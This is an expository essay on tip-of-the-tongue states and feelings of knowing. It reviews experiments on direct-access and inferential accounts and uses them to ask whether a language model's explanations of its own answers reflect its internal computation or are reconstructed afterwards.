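# Direct access or inference: tip-of-the-tongue states and language models' reports about their own reasoning

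## What a tip-of-the-tongue state is, and the question it raises about models

In a tip-of-the-tongue state (TOT), a person cannot recall a word but feels that they know it and that it is about to come to them. Psychologists call the missing word the target. People's names are the most common targets, but song lyrics, trivia answers and ordinary nouns are also possible. In *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, Alan Brown (1991) concluded from diary studies that younger adults report one or two TOTs a week and older adults two to four. People find the word during about half of their TOTs.

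*Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, the first chapter of a book on the subject, opens with a typical case. A psychologist boarded a plane and saw a famous actor across the aisle. He could list the man's films, including *The Godfather* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and name a character the man had played, but he couldn't recall the actor's name. He was so sure he knew it that he caught himself staring. Then he remembered that the name was Duvall.

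He failed to retrieve a name and, at the same time, felt that it was near. Koriat and Nussinson (2014), in *What Do We Know When We Forget?*, call these features seemingly inconsistent, and this odd combination drew psychologists to TOTs. Each can occur without the other. People often fail to recall things without any feeling of closeness, and sometimes a person feels sure of a word and turns out not to know it. Researchers have used the term for both the failure and the feeling. Schwartz (2006), in *Tip-of-the-tongue states as metacognition*, argues that it should refer to the feeling, which is an experience *about* one's memory, and that the failure to retrieve is a separate matter. On that usage, the only way to find out whether someone is in a TOT is to ask. The answer is a self-report, but an experimenter can check it by seeing whether the person later recalls or recognises the particular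 word.

### Brown and McNeill's experiment

William James described the tip-of-the-tongue state in 1890 as a gap in consciousness "that is intensely active". The first experiment came only in 1966, when the Harvard psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill published *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*. They began by observing themselves. One of them could not recall the street where a relative lived, and thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord. The street was Cornish. All four names begin with *Co* and have two syllables with the stress on the first. A few such cases could be coincidence, so Brown and McNeill needed a way to produce many tip-of-the-tongue states.

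They read out dictionary definitions of uncommon words and asked people for the word. A trial run with nine people produced 57 TOTs, and a person in one clearly looked to be in "mild torment, something like the brink of a sneeze". For the main experiment they recruited 56 Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates and chose 49 words, including *apse*, *nepotism*, *ambergris* and *sampan*. These words appear in print at least once in four million words but less than once in a million, so they expected students to recognise them without always being able to produce them.

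After each definition, students who had thought of the word waited, as did those who had no idea what it was. The experimenters told students that they were in a TOT if they could not think of the word but felt sure they knew it and felt it was "on the verge of coming back". Students in a TOT were to raise a hand and then fill in a sheet. On it they guessed the word's number of syllables and first letter, and listed any words that had come to mind, separating those that seemed to sound like the target from those that seemed to resemble it in meaning. Finally, the experimenter read out the target, and each of these students marked whether it was the word they had been looking for.

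The students reported 360 TOTs, about 13% of all attempts. In 233 of them, the student recognised the word or had already found the one they were after, so Brown and McNeill could score the guesses. In the other 127, the student rejected the word and never came up with another.

| What students produced during a TOT | Right number of syllables | Right first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct guesses | 57% | 57% |
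| Words that seemed to sound like the target | 48% | 49% |
| Words that seemed close to it in meaning | 20% | 8% |

The bottom row is the baseline. A definition gives a word's meaning but not its sound, so a student who knew only the definition of *sampan* could still offer *barge*, *houseboat* or *junk*. Students also offered *Saipan*, *sarong* and the invented *sympoon*, which the definition cannot explain because they resemble *sampan* in sound.

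Guesses were more accurate when students were closer to recalling the word. Students who recognized the target only when they heard it had guessed its first letter correctly 42% of the time. Students who recalled the intended word unaided, before hearing it, had guessed correctly in 20 of 36 cases (56%). These 36 cases are stronger evidence than their small number suggests. A student who hears *sextant* might readily agree that it was the word all along, but these students had found the word before anyone could suggest it.

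However, Brown and McNeill took guesses only from students in a TOT state, so they could not show that those students knew more about the word than students who could not recall it and were not in a TOT state. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, ran a modified version, also with 56 people, that asked for guesses in both conditions. They broadly confirmed the finding, but accuracy varied greatly between kinds of TOT, and researchers still dispute how much of this partial information goes beyond good guessing.

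Later studies, many of which Koriat and Nussinson collect, widened the list of what people can report. Italian speakers could give the grammatical gender of the missing noun. Deaf signers who could not recall a sign in American Sign Language could usually describe some of its features, such as the shape, position or movement of the hand. People who could not name a celebrity in a photograph could often state the person's profession. Koriat and Nussinson argue that what people recall depends on what they are trying to do, so that someone looking for a word to fit a meaning recalls bits of its sound, while someone trying to remember what a word means recalls bits of the meaning.

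### Feelings of knowing

The feeling of knowing, which is closely related to the TOT, is the judgment that one would recognise an answer one cannot recall. In the standard test, introduced by J. T. Hart in 1965, people try to answer a question. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer, and then choose among alternatives. Hart found that the judgments predicted whether people chose correctly.

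Alan Brown distinguishes TOTs from feelings of knowing in two ways. A TOT arises on its own, while an experimenter can ask for a feeling of knowing about any item a person has failed to recall. And a person in a TOT expects to *recall* the word, while a person with a feeling of knowing expects only to recognize it. When Yaniv and Meyer asked for both judgments in 1987, some people denied being in a TOT but still reported a high feeling of knowing. Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto review later evidence in *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity* (2025) and conclude that the two share some mechanisms but not others. A load on working memory affects the two judgments differently, and brain imaging shows overlapping but distinct activity. A result about one is therefore evidence about the other, but not proof.

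### Two accounts of the feeling

On the direct-access view, a TOT is caused by the stored word itself, which is active enough for the person to sense but not to produce. The man on the plane would have felt close to the name because it was already partly active in his memory. Supporters of this view disagree about whether a wrong word blocks the right one or the right one is too weakly activated.

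On the inferential view, a TOT is a judgment based on evidence other than the target. The man recognized the actor's face and easily recalled his films, and someone who knows that much about an actor very probably knows his name. The name itself may have contributed nothing to the feeling.

Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, makes the same distinction for both feelings of knowing and TOTs. The view he calls trace access assumes a special mechanism that detects the target in memory before any attempt to retrieve it. He argues that people don't have that kind of direct knowledge.

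Brown and McNeill gave a direct-access explanation. They compared memory for words to a drawer of filing cards, each holding a word and its definition. The definition of *sextant* put nine of the 56 students in a TOT. In such a case, they proposed, the search finds the card with the matching definition, but only part of the word is legible, perhaps an S at the start and a T at the end. The person therefore knows that the word is there, can guess its first letter, and will think of *secant* and *sextet*. Brown and McNeill thought the middle letters were faint rather than missing, because students sometimes went on to recall the whole word without help.

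The accuracy of TOTs doesn't settle the matter in favour of direct access. People who recognise an actor's face and know his films usually do know his name, so a feeling based only on the face and the films would also be right most of the time. Both views predict that TOTs will tend to be accurate, but they differ over the cause.

Psychologists were slow to study that difference, and in 1989 the memory researcher Endel Tulving offered a reason. He thought his colleagues were assuming, without saying so, that there is general agreement between "what people know, how they behave, and what they experience". He called this assumption the doctrine of concordance. If it holds, nobody needs to study experience separately, because behaviour already reveals it. Tulving thought it often fails. For example, a past event can affect how patients with amnesia behave even though they have no experience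 of remembering it.

Tulving did not explain why the three diverge. Schwartz proposed an explanation in 1999, using TOTs as his example, and Schwartz and Cleary (2025) restate it in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*. One set of processes may produce the retrieval failure and a different set the accompanying feeling. A person may fail to say *sextant* because the sound of the word is out of reach, and feel close to it because the question is familiar and related facts have come to mind. The two will usually vary together, but an experimenter with the right manipulation should be able to change one without changing the other. The *Introduction and History* chapter reports that most researchers now accept that something other than retrieval itself produces TOTs, and it states that it is written from that position.

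### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of them.

The program first replaces each token of the text with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. At each layer the model draws in information from earlier positions in the text and updates the list at every position. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

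$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more rounds.

Training, not a programmer, produces the rules by which the layers update the numbers. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal settings until the model is good at predicting existing text, most of it written by people. Further training then favours useful answers. Researchers with access to a model can record every activation, but these numbers are unlabelled and it is hard to work out what they represent.

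Many models now produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can affect the answer. But it is output like any other, produced one token at a time, and the model's layers may do computation that never appears in it.

When a user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model generates it in the same way, from a longer text that now contains the question, the answer and the request. The model has no separate log of its reasoning, but its layers can draw on activations from earlier positions, including those computed just before it answered. Part of the original computation is therefore available when the explanation begins. The explanation may not use it, because the visible words and what the model learned in training about how people explain themselves may be enough to produce a convincing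 account.

Suppose a user gives a model the definition that Brown and McNeill read to their students, of a navigational instrument for measuring the altitude of the sun and stars at sea, and the model answers "sextant". When the user asks how it got there, the model says it first considered "astrolabe" but dropped it because the astrolabe is an older and less exact instrument. Perhaps activations representing the astrolabe did build up before the answer and then subside, and the reply draws on them. Or perhaps the model put the story together from the question, the answer and general knowledge of navigation, as any reader with an encyclopaedia could. The reply would read the same either way. It might be true even if the model put it together afterwards, just as the man on the plane could have been right that he knew the actor's name, judging from only a familiar face and a list of films.

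## Direct access: blocking, incomplete activation and weak links to sound

On the direct-access view, the missing word itself causes the feeling, so its supporters need to explain why someone can't produce a word that is active in memory. They have three accounts. To compare them, suppose one of Brown and McNeill's students hears the definition of *sextant* and can think only of *sexton*, the caretaker of a church.

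### Three accounts of one failure

According to the blocking hypothesis, which goes back to Robert Woodworth in the 1920s, the search starts well but reaches *sexton* first, perhaps because the student came across that word more recently. The student sees that it is wrong, but a word is easier to retrieve once it has come to mind, so the next attempt ends at *sexton* again. In some versions, an active word also directly lowers the activation of words that sound like it. Woodworth recommended a rest, to let the wrong word lose its advantage. In a 1984 diary study by Reason and Lucas, which Brown reviews, people rated more than three quarters of their wrong words as more common or more recently used than the target.

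On the incomplete-activation hypothesis, the definition activates *sextant* along with some words related to it in sound and meaning. The student can recall a word only if its activation passes a threshold, and the activation of *sextant*, which the student hardly ever uses, is too weak. *Sexton* passes the threshold but doesn't block *sextant*, so a student who had never heard of a sexton would also fail to recall the word.

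The transmission-deficit model, which Deborah Burke, Donald MacKay and colleagues published in 1991, is a more detailed version of incomplete activation. Rastle and Burke (1996), in *Priming the Tip of the Tongue*, set out how it works. Memory is a network in which each word has its own unit. Links connect this unit to units for the word's meaning on one side and to units for its syllables and single sounds on the other. For *sextant*, the process would go like this:

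1. The definition activates units for meaning, such as navigation, angles and stars.
2. Their links converge on the unit for *sextant* and activate it. The student has now found the right word, and on this model also feels that they know it.
3. Excitation passes from the word unit towards the sounds. Enough reaches the first syllable, but the links to the second are too weak.
4. Excitation also flows back up from the first syllable to other words that contain it, and *sexton* comes to mind.

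Links weaken with age and disuse. A word's meaning has many links that converge on the word unit, so one weak link matters little, but a sound usually depends on a single link. This is why, in the model, the failure occurs in retrieving the sounds. It also explains why older people have more TOTs even though their vocabulary does not decline.

The accounts differ on what would happen if an experimenter said "sexton" to the student. If the blocking account is right, *sextant* should become harder to find. If either of the others is right, it should become easier, because *sexton* supplies some of the missing sounds.

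### Does a similar-sounding word hinder or help?

The first results favoured blocking. Jones and Langford (1987), in *Phonological Blocking in the Tip of the Tongue State*, adapted Brown and McNeill's method by presenting a cue word with each definition. As Brown reports, people had TOTs on 22% of definitions when the cue sounded like the target and on 18% when it did not. Similarity in meaning made no difference. In 1989, Jones used closer matches that shared the target's first letter and number of syllables. People had TOTs on 13% of definitions after a cue similar in sound, 12% after one similar in both sound and meaning, 8% after one similar in meaning only and 7% after an unrelated word. A similar-sounding cue also produced more TOTs when it came after the definition, once the search had begun, than when it came before. Jones argued that if the target merely lacked activation, a late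 cue should have helped most. Maylor (1990), in *Age, Blocking and the Tip of the Tongue State*, also found more TOTs after similar-sounding words in people aged 52 to 78, though the effect shrank with age.

However, a rise in TOTs is ambiguous, because a person who is not in a TOT may have recalled the word or may have no idea what it is. The cue may have hindered people who would otherwise have recalled the word, or it may have brought people who would otherwise have had no idea closer to recalling it. Jones did not report how many people recalled the word, so his data fit either explanation. He also used a different set of definitions for each type of cue, so an unusually hard set could look like an effect of the cue.

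Meyer and Bock (1992) dealt with both problems in *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon: Blocking or Partial Activation?* They counted correct answers as well as TOTs, and they rotated the cues so that every definition appeared with every type of cue. In their first experiment, 411 students tried 36 definitions, nearly all of them Jones's. In a later one, 261 students worked with Jones's original pairing of definitions and cue types.

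| Cue's relation to the target | Correct, cues rotated | TOTs, cues rotated | Correct, Jones's pairing | TOTs, Jones's pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | 1,013 | 628 | 375 | 402 |
| Similar meaning | 951 | 682 | 434 | 277 |
| Both | not used | not used | 388 | 504 |
| Neither | 917 | 658 | 577 | 392 |

With the cues rotated, similar-sounding words produced the most correct answers and the fewest TOTs, although the difference in TOTs between similar-sounding and unrelated cues just missed statistical significance. The benefit was small, at about two extra correct answers per hundred attempts. It was clearer in an experiment with 348 other students, who saw a cue only after trying and failing to find the word. They then produced 108 correct answers after similar-sounding cues, 49 after cues similar in meaning and 28 after unrelated cues.

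With Jones's pairing of cues and definitions, similar-sounding cues appeared to impair recall. Meyer and Bock showed that the definitions were the likelier cause, because the words Jones had paired with similar-sounding cues were harder to recall even without a cue. When the 348 students made their first attempts, before seeing any cue, an average of 43.5 recalled the target for each definition in Jones's similar-sound set, compared with 74 for each definition in his unrelated set. (The paper prints these figures as percentages, but they add up to its total of 2,065 correct answers only if they are numbers of students per definition.)

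Maylor had made the same check and found no such difference, but had tested only seven people, who were older than the students and British. The words that Jones had paired with cues similar in both sound and meaning are a better reason for caution. The students recalled these words fairly well without a cue, but with the cue they recalled few and had many TOTs. Meyer and Bock had not included such cues when they rotated the others and could not say what the cues had contributed.

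Perfect and Hanley reached a similar conclusion about Jones's work in the same year. James and Burke (2000) report in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* that Perfect and Hanley also found that the questions in Jones's similar-sound set caused more TOTs whatever the cue. But in Perfect and Hanley's study, similar-sounding cues improved recall only slightly, and only compared with unrelated cues. They did not reduce TOTs compared with either unrelated cues or no cue. These results are stronger evidence against blocking than for incomplete activation.

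In all of these experiments, people could treat the cue as a hint. Someone who suspects that *axial* sounds like the answer can run through words beginning with A until *alchemy* turns up, but we learn little from this about how people normally find words. The later experiments therefore disguised the cues.

### Sounds without hints

Rastle and Burke had 30 students and 30 older adults read 45 words aloud and rate how hard each was to pronounce. The participants then took a ten-minute vocabulary test, followed by a quiz of 90 general knowledge questions, half of which had one of those words as the answer. Saying the answer earlier cut TOTs from 7.4% of questions to 3.7% among the students and from 15.6% to 9.5% among the older adults.

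In a second experiment, people judged how pleasant a word was, counted its syllables or counted its capital letters. If the fault lies in the links to sound, thinking about a word's meaning should not prevent TOTs any better than reading it does. As predicted, TOTs were equally common after all three tasks, although judging pleasantness produced the most correct answers. The students' results fit less well, because none of the tasks reduced their TOTs compared with a group who had not seen the words.

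These results fit the transmission-deficit model, but they don't refute blocking, because saying *sextant* ten minutes earlier would also help it compete with *sexton*. James and Burke ran a sharper test with 36 students and 36 older adults, using words that merely share sounds with the target. Before each of 114 questions, participants read ten words aloud, again supposedly to rate their pronunciation. In half of the lists, five words shared sounds with the answer. For *abdicate*, these were *indigent*, *abstract*, *truncate*, *tradition* and *locate*. Correct answers rose from 36% to 41% among the students and from 43% to 47% among the older adults, and TOTs fell slightly in both groups.

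In their other experiment, 18 students and 18 older adults read the list only after failing to answer, and then tried the question again.

| First response | Later correct, unrelated list | Later correct, list with shared sounds |
|---|---|---|
| TOT, students | 47.5% | 69.7% |
| TOT, older adults | 57.8% | 73.6% |
| "Don't know", students | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| "Don't know", older adults | 8.4% | 7.3% |

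The shared sounds helped people in a TOT but not people who had said they didn't know the answer. If participants had deliberately used the sounds to guess, both groups would probably have benefited. When Kozlowski told people in 1977 that a cue word might rhyme with the answer, the rhymes helped those who didn't know the word as much as those in a TOT. James and Burke's participants seem not to have noticed the connection, and one thought the lists were meant "to confuse me". The transmission-deficit model explains well why only people in a TOT benefited, because stronger links to a word's sounds help only when the word unit is active and can send activation along them. The numbers are small, since few questions produce TOTs, but 21 of the 28 participants who showed any difference recalled more after the lists with shared sounds.

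### Wrong words that come by themselves

Words that come to mind on their own seem to hinder recall more than the experimenter-supplied words discussed so far. Brown reports that in the diary study by Burke and colleagues, people took about three times as long to find the target when a related wrong word came to mind. James and Burke call it a paradox that such words delay recall while similar-sounding words supplied by an experimenter, as in Meyer and Bock's study, help it.

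Jones, in *Phonological Disruption in Word Production*, asks whether the wrong words that come to mind during a TOT cause it or are by-products of it. Burke and colleagues took them to be by-products. They thought the wrong word comes up because retrieval of the target has already failed, and that for a while afterwards it is easier to reach than the target, so it can prolong a TOT it did not start. The diaries can't establish that the wrong word prolongs the TOT, because a badly weakened link to the target might cause both the wrong word and the long wait. Only about half of the TOTs in the diary studies came with a related word, which is also hard to explain by blocking.

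A related word may block the target partly because people expect that it could be the answer. In experiments that Brown describes, seeing a related word before a definition made the target harder to retrieve, but not when people knew that the related word was never the answer. A person who thinks of *sexton* while looking for *sextant* has to consider it as a candidate, whereas someone who reads *truncate* aloud in a pronunciation task doesn't.

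People find more missing words after a break than when they keep trying, in line with Woodworth's advice. His explanation was that the blocking word fades during the break. If so, a break should mainly help people who had a blocking word. Kornell and Metcalfe tested this in 2006 by comparing TOTs with and without a blocking word and having people try again either at once or after a delay. The delay helped just as much when there was no blocking word, and they concluded that blockers don't block recall.

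Researchers who study recurring TOTs give the wrong word a different role. People who have a TOT for a word are more likely than chance to have another for the same word later, and Karin Humphreys and colleagues argue that this is because they learn the error. *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* (Oliver and Humphreys, 2019) summarises earlier evidence that a TOT is more likely to recur the longer people spend in it, and less likely to recur if they find the word themselves. Recurrence is also less likely if a hint about the word's sound leads them to it, but a hint about its meaning does not have this effect.

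To find out what people learn, Oliver and Humphreys then gave 40 students the same test twice, a week apart, and had them think aloud for 15 seconds about each definition. When a TOT recurred, some of the same material came to mind again in 26% of cases, against 13% when a student didn't know the word on either occasion. Material that sounded like the target, in particular, repeated far more often in recurring TOTs. They suggest that in some TOTs the network settles into a particular wrong pattern of sounds, and that each time it does, the path to that pattern gets stronger. On this account, *sexton* could help to cause the next failure even if it didn't cause the first. Most recurring TOTs showed no such repetition, although students may not have said everything that came to mind.

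*The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, a recent brain-imaging paper, still describes a longstanding debate between blocking and transmission deficits. In 1998, Harley and Bown found that TOTs were more likely for words with few similar-sounding neighbours. This contradicts one form of the blocking hypothesis, which holds that words with many such neighbours should cause the most trouble. The transmission-deficit model predicts the result, since the sounds of a word with few neighbours are rarely used.

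### Where retrieval stops

Most theories of speech divide word-finding into two steps, choosing a word with the right meaning and then assembling its sounds. They usually place the tip-of-the-tongue (TOT) state between these steps. The standard experiments can't test this properly because they ask people to name a word from its definition, which supplies much of the meaning. A person who knows what a sextant does but can't name it may be relying on the definition they were just given.

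*Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval* (Ball, 2025) used cues that gave no information about the missing word, including its meaning. Participants studied pairs of words and later saw one word from a pair. If they couldn't recall the other, they reported whether they were in a TOT and then chose which of four options was related to it. The right option resembled the missing word in meaning, sound or spelling, each tested in a separate experiment with just under a hundred people. People in a TOT did better than people who had simply forgotten the word, but only when the right option sounded similar to it.

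That is hard to reconcile with the two-step account, in which someone with access to part of a word's sound should already have its meaning. Ball also built a computer model in which retrieving a word's meaning gives access to its sound and spelling, but no one combination of settings reproduced both what people recalled and what they chose. However, the participants had only just learned the pairs, so their difficulty may have been with the new link between the two words, which would be a different failure from losing the sounds of a familiar word.

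Retrieval may also stop at different steps in different TOTs. Gollan and Brown argued in 2006 that people who find or recognise the word had probably completed the first step, picking out a word. When they never find or recognise it, as in 127 of Brown and McNeill's 360 cases, there is no sign that they had completed even that step.

### From a missing word to the feeling that it is there

All these theories explain why the student can't say *sextant*, but not yet why the student feels close to it. A person can fail to retrieve a word without feeling close to it. Schwartz's distinction between the failure and the feeling matters because supporters of direct access often show that a target is partly active and treat the feeling as explained.

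To explain the feeling, direct-access accounts also need the premise that people can detect that a word is active in memory before they retrieve it, and that detecting it produces the feeling. J. T. Hart stated this explicitly in the 1960s, when he described the feeling of knowing as an indicator of what is in storage. Koriat (1995) observes that many later discussions of feelings of knowing and TOTs adopted Hart's view without stating it. In the transmission-deficit model, the premise is part of one step, in which a feeling of knowing accompanies activation of the word unit. The sound-priming results concern the links from that unit to the word's sounds, and they would be the same if the feeling had a different source.

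Blocking fits the direct-access premise badly. If *sexton* suppresses *sextant*, there is less activation of *sextant* to detect. Reason and Lucas suggested that the wrong word gives people a sense of being close, but then the feeling comes from something other than the target, as the inferential view holds.

The main argument for the premise is that TOTs are accurate. People in a TOT can't produce the word, but they turn out to know it far more often than people who say they don't know it. The feeling must therefore depend on something that goes with having the word in memory, and the obvious candidate is the word itself.

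People's TOT reports are a good guide to whether they know the word. In James and Burke's second experiment, when the word lists gave no help, people later recalled about half of the words for which they had reported a TOT and very few of those they had said they didn't know. In their first experiment, students in a TOT picked the expected answer from four options roughly 70% of the time, and older adults roughly 75% (chance is 25%). In the diary study by Burke and colleagues, people eventually found 96% of their missing words.

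People in a TOT also guess well about the word's form. Brown gives the figures from Koriat and Lieblich's comparison:

| Guess | Correct in a TOT | Correct when the word was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 71% | 10% |
| Last letter | 69% | 17% |
| Number of syllables | 80% | 38% |

Some of this partial information comes from general knowledge. Even people who didn't know the word got the number of syllables right 38% of the time, since a medical term, for example, is likely to be long. Students in Meyer and Bock's experiments often copied the first letter of the cue, and after a correction for this, only about a fifth of their first-letter guesses were right. Later work suggests that some of the apparent partial information is illusory.

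In 1987, Yaniv and Meyer found a more direct sign that the target is active. They had people decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. After failing to recall a target in a TOT, people recognised it as a word faster than they recognised a control word. Naito and Komatsu later found no such advantage on a different test, but they had waited perhaps five to ten minutes, and the activation may have faded.

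These findings support the claim that the target is often partly active during a TOT. They don't show that people sense the activation, because a feeling based on a familiar question or on related facts would also usually be right.

Correct first letters are weaker evidence than they seem, even for supporters of the transmission-deficit model. In that model the feeling arises at the word unit, before any sounds become active, so a person can have it without knowing that the word starts with S. In Rastle and Burke's study, older adults had more TOTs than students but reported fewer features of the missing word, 0.09 per TOT against 0.83. Their feeling of closeness therefore did not usually come from a letter or syllable that they could report.

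Rastle and Burke may also have found a case of inference. Their second experiment did not reduce the students' TOTs, and they suspected the design was flawed because every answer had appeared in the earlier task and some students had noticed. They suggest that these students reported TOTs because they felt they must know a word they had just seen. If so, some of the reported TOTs came from the students' belief that the answers were words from the earlier task.

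In 2011, Schwartz and Metcalfe proposed a theory that applies direct access to retrieval but not to the TOT feeling. As Ball describes it, a search may retrieve part of the target, and a separate monitoring process then uses whatever information is available to judge whether recall is likely. The TOT begins when this process judges recall likely enough.

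## Inference: familiar cues, related facts and illusory states

According to inferential theories, a monitoring process judges how likely recall is from two main sources. One is the familiarity of the question's terms, which leads people to infer that they know the answer. The other is whatever comes to mind during the search, such as a related fact, a first letter or a wrong name. An experimenter can try to change either one without improving memory for the target. If the feeling still changes, memory for the target can't be its only cause.

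### Familiar questions

In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed people arithmetic problems such as 29 × 32 and gave them less than a second to say whether they would recall the answer or work it out. Some problems came up many times, so people learned the answers. Reder and Ritter then showed the same numbers with a different operation. People had not learned the answers to these new problems but often chose recall, and they chose it more often for numbers they had seen more.

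The cue-familiarity account generalises from cases like this. People treat the familiarity of the cue (the question, face or word that starts the search) as a sign that they know the answer. This is usually reliable, because someone who has often come across the terms of a question has probably come across the answer too.

A quick choice about arithmetic is some way from a TOT. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) tested the idea on both feelings of knowing and TOTs, using pairs of words. People studied two lists of pairs, then saw the first word of a pair (the cue) and tried to recall the second (the target). What varied was the matching pair in the other list. If the tested pair were *river–candle*, for example, the design would look like this:

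| Pair in the other list | Times the cue appears | Expected effect on memory for *candle* |
|---|---|---|
| *river–candle* | Twice | Large benefit |
| *river–lantern* | Twice | Some benefit |
| *river–ticket* | Twice | None, or interference |
| *garden–ticket* | Once | None |

If the feeling comes from the target, it should be strongest in the first row and weak in the last two. If it comes from the cue, it should be about equal in the first three rows and weaker in the last. Memory for the targets depended on the other pair, but people reported stronger feelings of knowing and more TOTs when they had seen the cue twice, whether or not the repetition had helped them learn the target.

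The third row is the most informative because seeing *river* with the wrong partner strengthens the feeling without helping people recall *candle*. However, people may remember that partner, *ticket*, when they see *river* again, so some of the effect could come from what they recall rather than from the familiarity of the cue.

### The accessibility account

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argues that the feeling of knowing comes mainly from what people recall. He first explains how direct access could work. A computer keeps a directory of file names, so a user can check that a file exists without opening it. If memory had a similar directory, people could know that a word was stored before they tried to retrieve it.

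On Koriat's accessibility account, people find out whether they know something only by searching memory for it, not by consulting a directory of what memory contains. A failed search still turns up fragments, associations and wrong candidates. The more of these there are, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly check which of them are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

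Earlier experiments couldn't test that last claim. In 1973, Blake had people memorise strings of three letters. They expected to recognise the string 32% of the time when they had recalled none of its letters correctly, and 73% of the time when they had recalled two. But Blake made them give three letters on every trial and counted only the correct ones. Explaining the feeling by the number of *correct* letters assumes that people can tell which of their letters are correct, which is the ability that needs explaining.

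Koriat tested thirty students at the University of Haifa on 40 trials each. On each trial they saw four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second and then spent 18 seconds naming the colours of words on a screen. Next they reported as many of the letters as they could, and were allowed to leave letters out. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong one cancelled the points for that trial, so students had reason to leave out letters they doubted. Finally, they estimated their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and then took that test.

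| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average estimate | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

Students' estimates of their chances of recognising the string rose steadily with the number of letters they reported. Those who reported no letters did no better than chance (12.5%), so they showed no sign of hidden knowledge that a directory could list. Those who reported one letter recognised the string about half the time but put their chances at only 21%. With direct access to the stored string, they should have been more confident. These two results come from only 10 and 21 students, though.

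Wrong letters strengthened the feeling too. Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the average estimate was higher with more wrong letters, even though recognition was usually worse. On two trials a student reported four wrong letters. Both times they were the string from the previous trial, and the average estimate was 90%. (Across all trials, estimates were usually lower when there were more wrong letters, but only because those trials also had fewer correct ones.)

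It may seem odd that such an undiscriminating feeling is usually accurate. To see why, let $C$ be the number of correct letters a student reports, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $T = C + W$ the total. Let $R$ be 1 if the student recognises the string and 0 if not. If the feeling depends only on $T$, then it predicts recognition to the extent that $T$ and $R$ rise and fall together, and their covariance has two parts:

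$$\operatorname{cov}(T,R) = \operatorname{cov}(C,R) + \operatorname{cov}(W,R)$$

The first part is positive and the second negative. In Koriat's data the first was larger, because 89% of the reported letters were correct and the number of correct letters varied about three times as much as the number of wrong ones. The total number of letters reported correlated at 0.83 with the number of correct letters and not at all with the number of wrong ones. A student who went only by how many letters came to mind would therefore usually have been right.

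By the same reasoning, if a question tends to bring wrong answers to mind, a stronger feeling of knowing should go with less accurate answers. Koriat had found this pattern in the 1970s, when people tried to match pairs of English opposites with pairs from unrelated languages. A stronger feeling of knowing went with more accurate matches on items that most people got right, but with less accurate matches on items that most people got wrong.

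In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995), Koriat sorted general knowledge questions by how often they prompted any answer, right or wrong. People had a stronger feeling of knowing for questions that prompted answers more often, regardless of whether they later recognised the right answer. A question about the capital of Australia makes many people think of Sydney, and their feeling that they know the capital may come more from thinking of Sydney than from any memory of Canberra. In *Metamemory* (1998), he warns that such errors can have troubling consequences because people generally trust these feelings.

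The accessibility account still gives the target a role. Correct letters come from the stored string, so a well-learned string produces a stronger feeling. Koriat and supporters of direct access disagree about how the target affects this feeling. For Koriat, the target contributes only through what it brings to mind, and a letter left over from the previous trial can contribute in the same way.

Koriat used nonsense strings to keep familiarity and general knowledge out of the experiment. With ordinary questions, the familiarity of the cue and the information people retrieve probably both contribute. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (2001), Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that familiarity acts first. If the cue is familiar enough, people search their memory, and what they find affects their feeling of knowing. If it isn't, how much they could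 have found makes little difference. The man on the plane would first have felt that he knew the face, and the films that came to mind would then have strengthened his sense that he knew the name.

### TOTs for names that don't exist

If related facts strengthen the feeling, people should have more TOTs for things they know more about, even when the extra knowledge doesn't help them find the name. Schwartz and Smith (1997), in *The retrieval of related information influences tip-of-the-tongue states*, tested this with imaginary animals. Because the animals were new to everyone, the experimenters could control what participants learned and know which name they were trying to recall, neither of which is possible with dictionary definitions.

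People learned only a name and a home country for some animals. For a second set of animals they also saw a drawing, and for a third they saw a drawing and read about the animal's size and diet. People had more TOTs for the animals with drawings or further facts, although they were no better at remembering those animals' names. Knowing what an animal looks like seems to make people feel closer to its name, even though it doesn't tell them what the name is.

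Schwartz (1998), in *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, studied TOTs that occur when there is no answer to retrieve. In one experiment, people saw imaginary animals, some with names and some without, and some people later had TOTs for the unnamed animals. In another, he mixed about 20 questions that have no correct answer with ordinary general knowledge questions. All 31 participants had at least one TOT for a question with no answer.

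These illusory TOTs are hard for the direct-access view to explain, because a word that doesn't exist can't be active in memory. A supporter could reply that people were looking for some other word. Mercury has no moon, but someone asked to name it may be close to recalling Phobos, a moon of Mars, and that word could well be partly active. Similarly, someone looking at an unnamed animal may be searching for the name of a different one. A supporter who replies this way can still claim that *some* active word causes the feeling, but must give up the stronger claim that a TOT detects the answer to the question.

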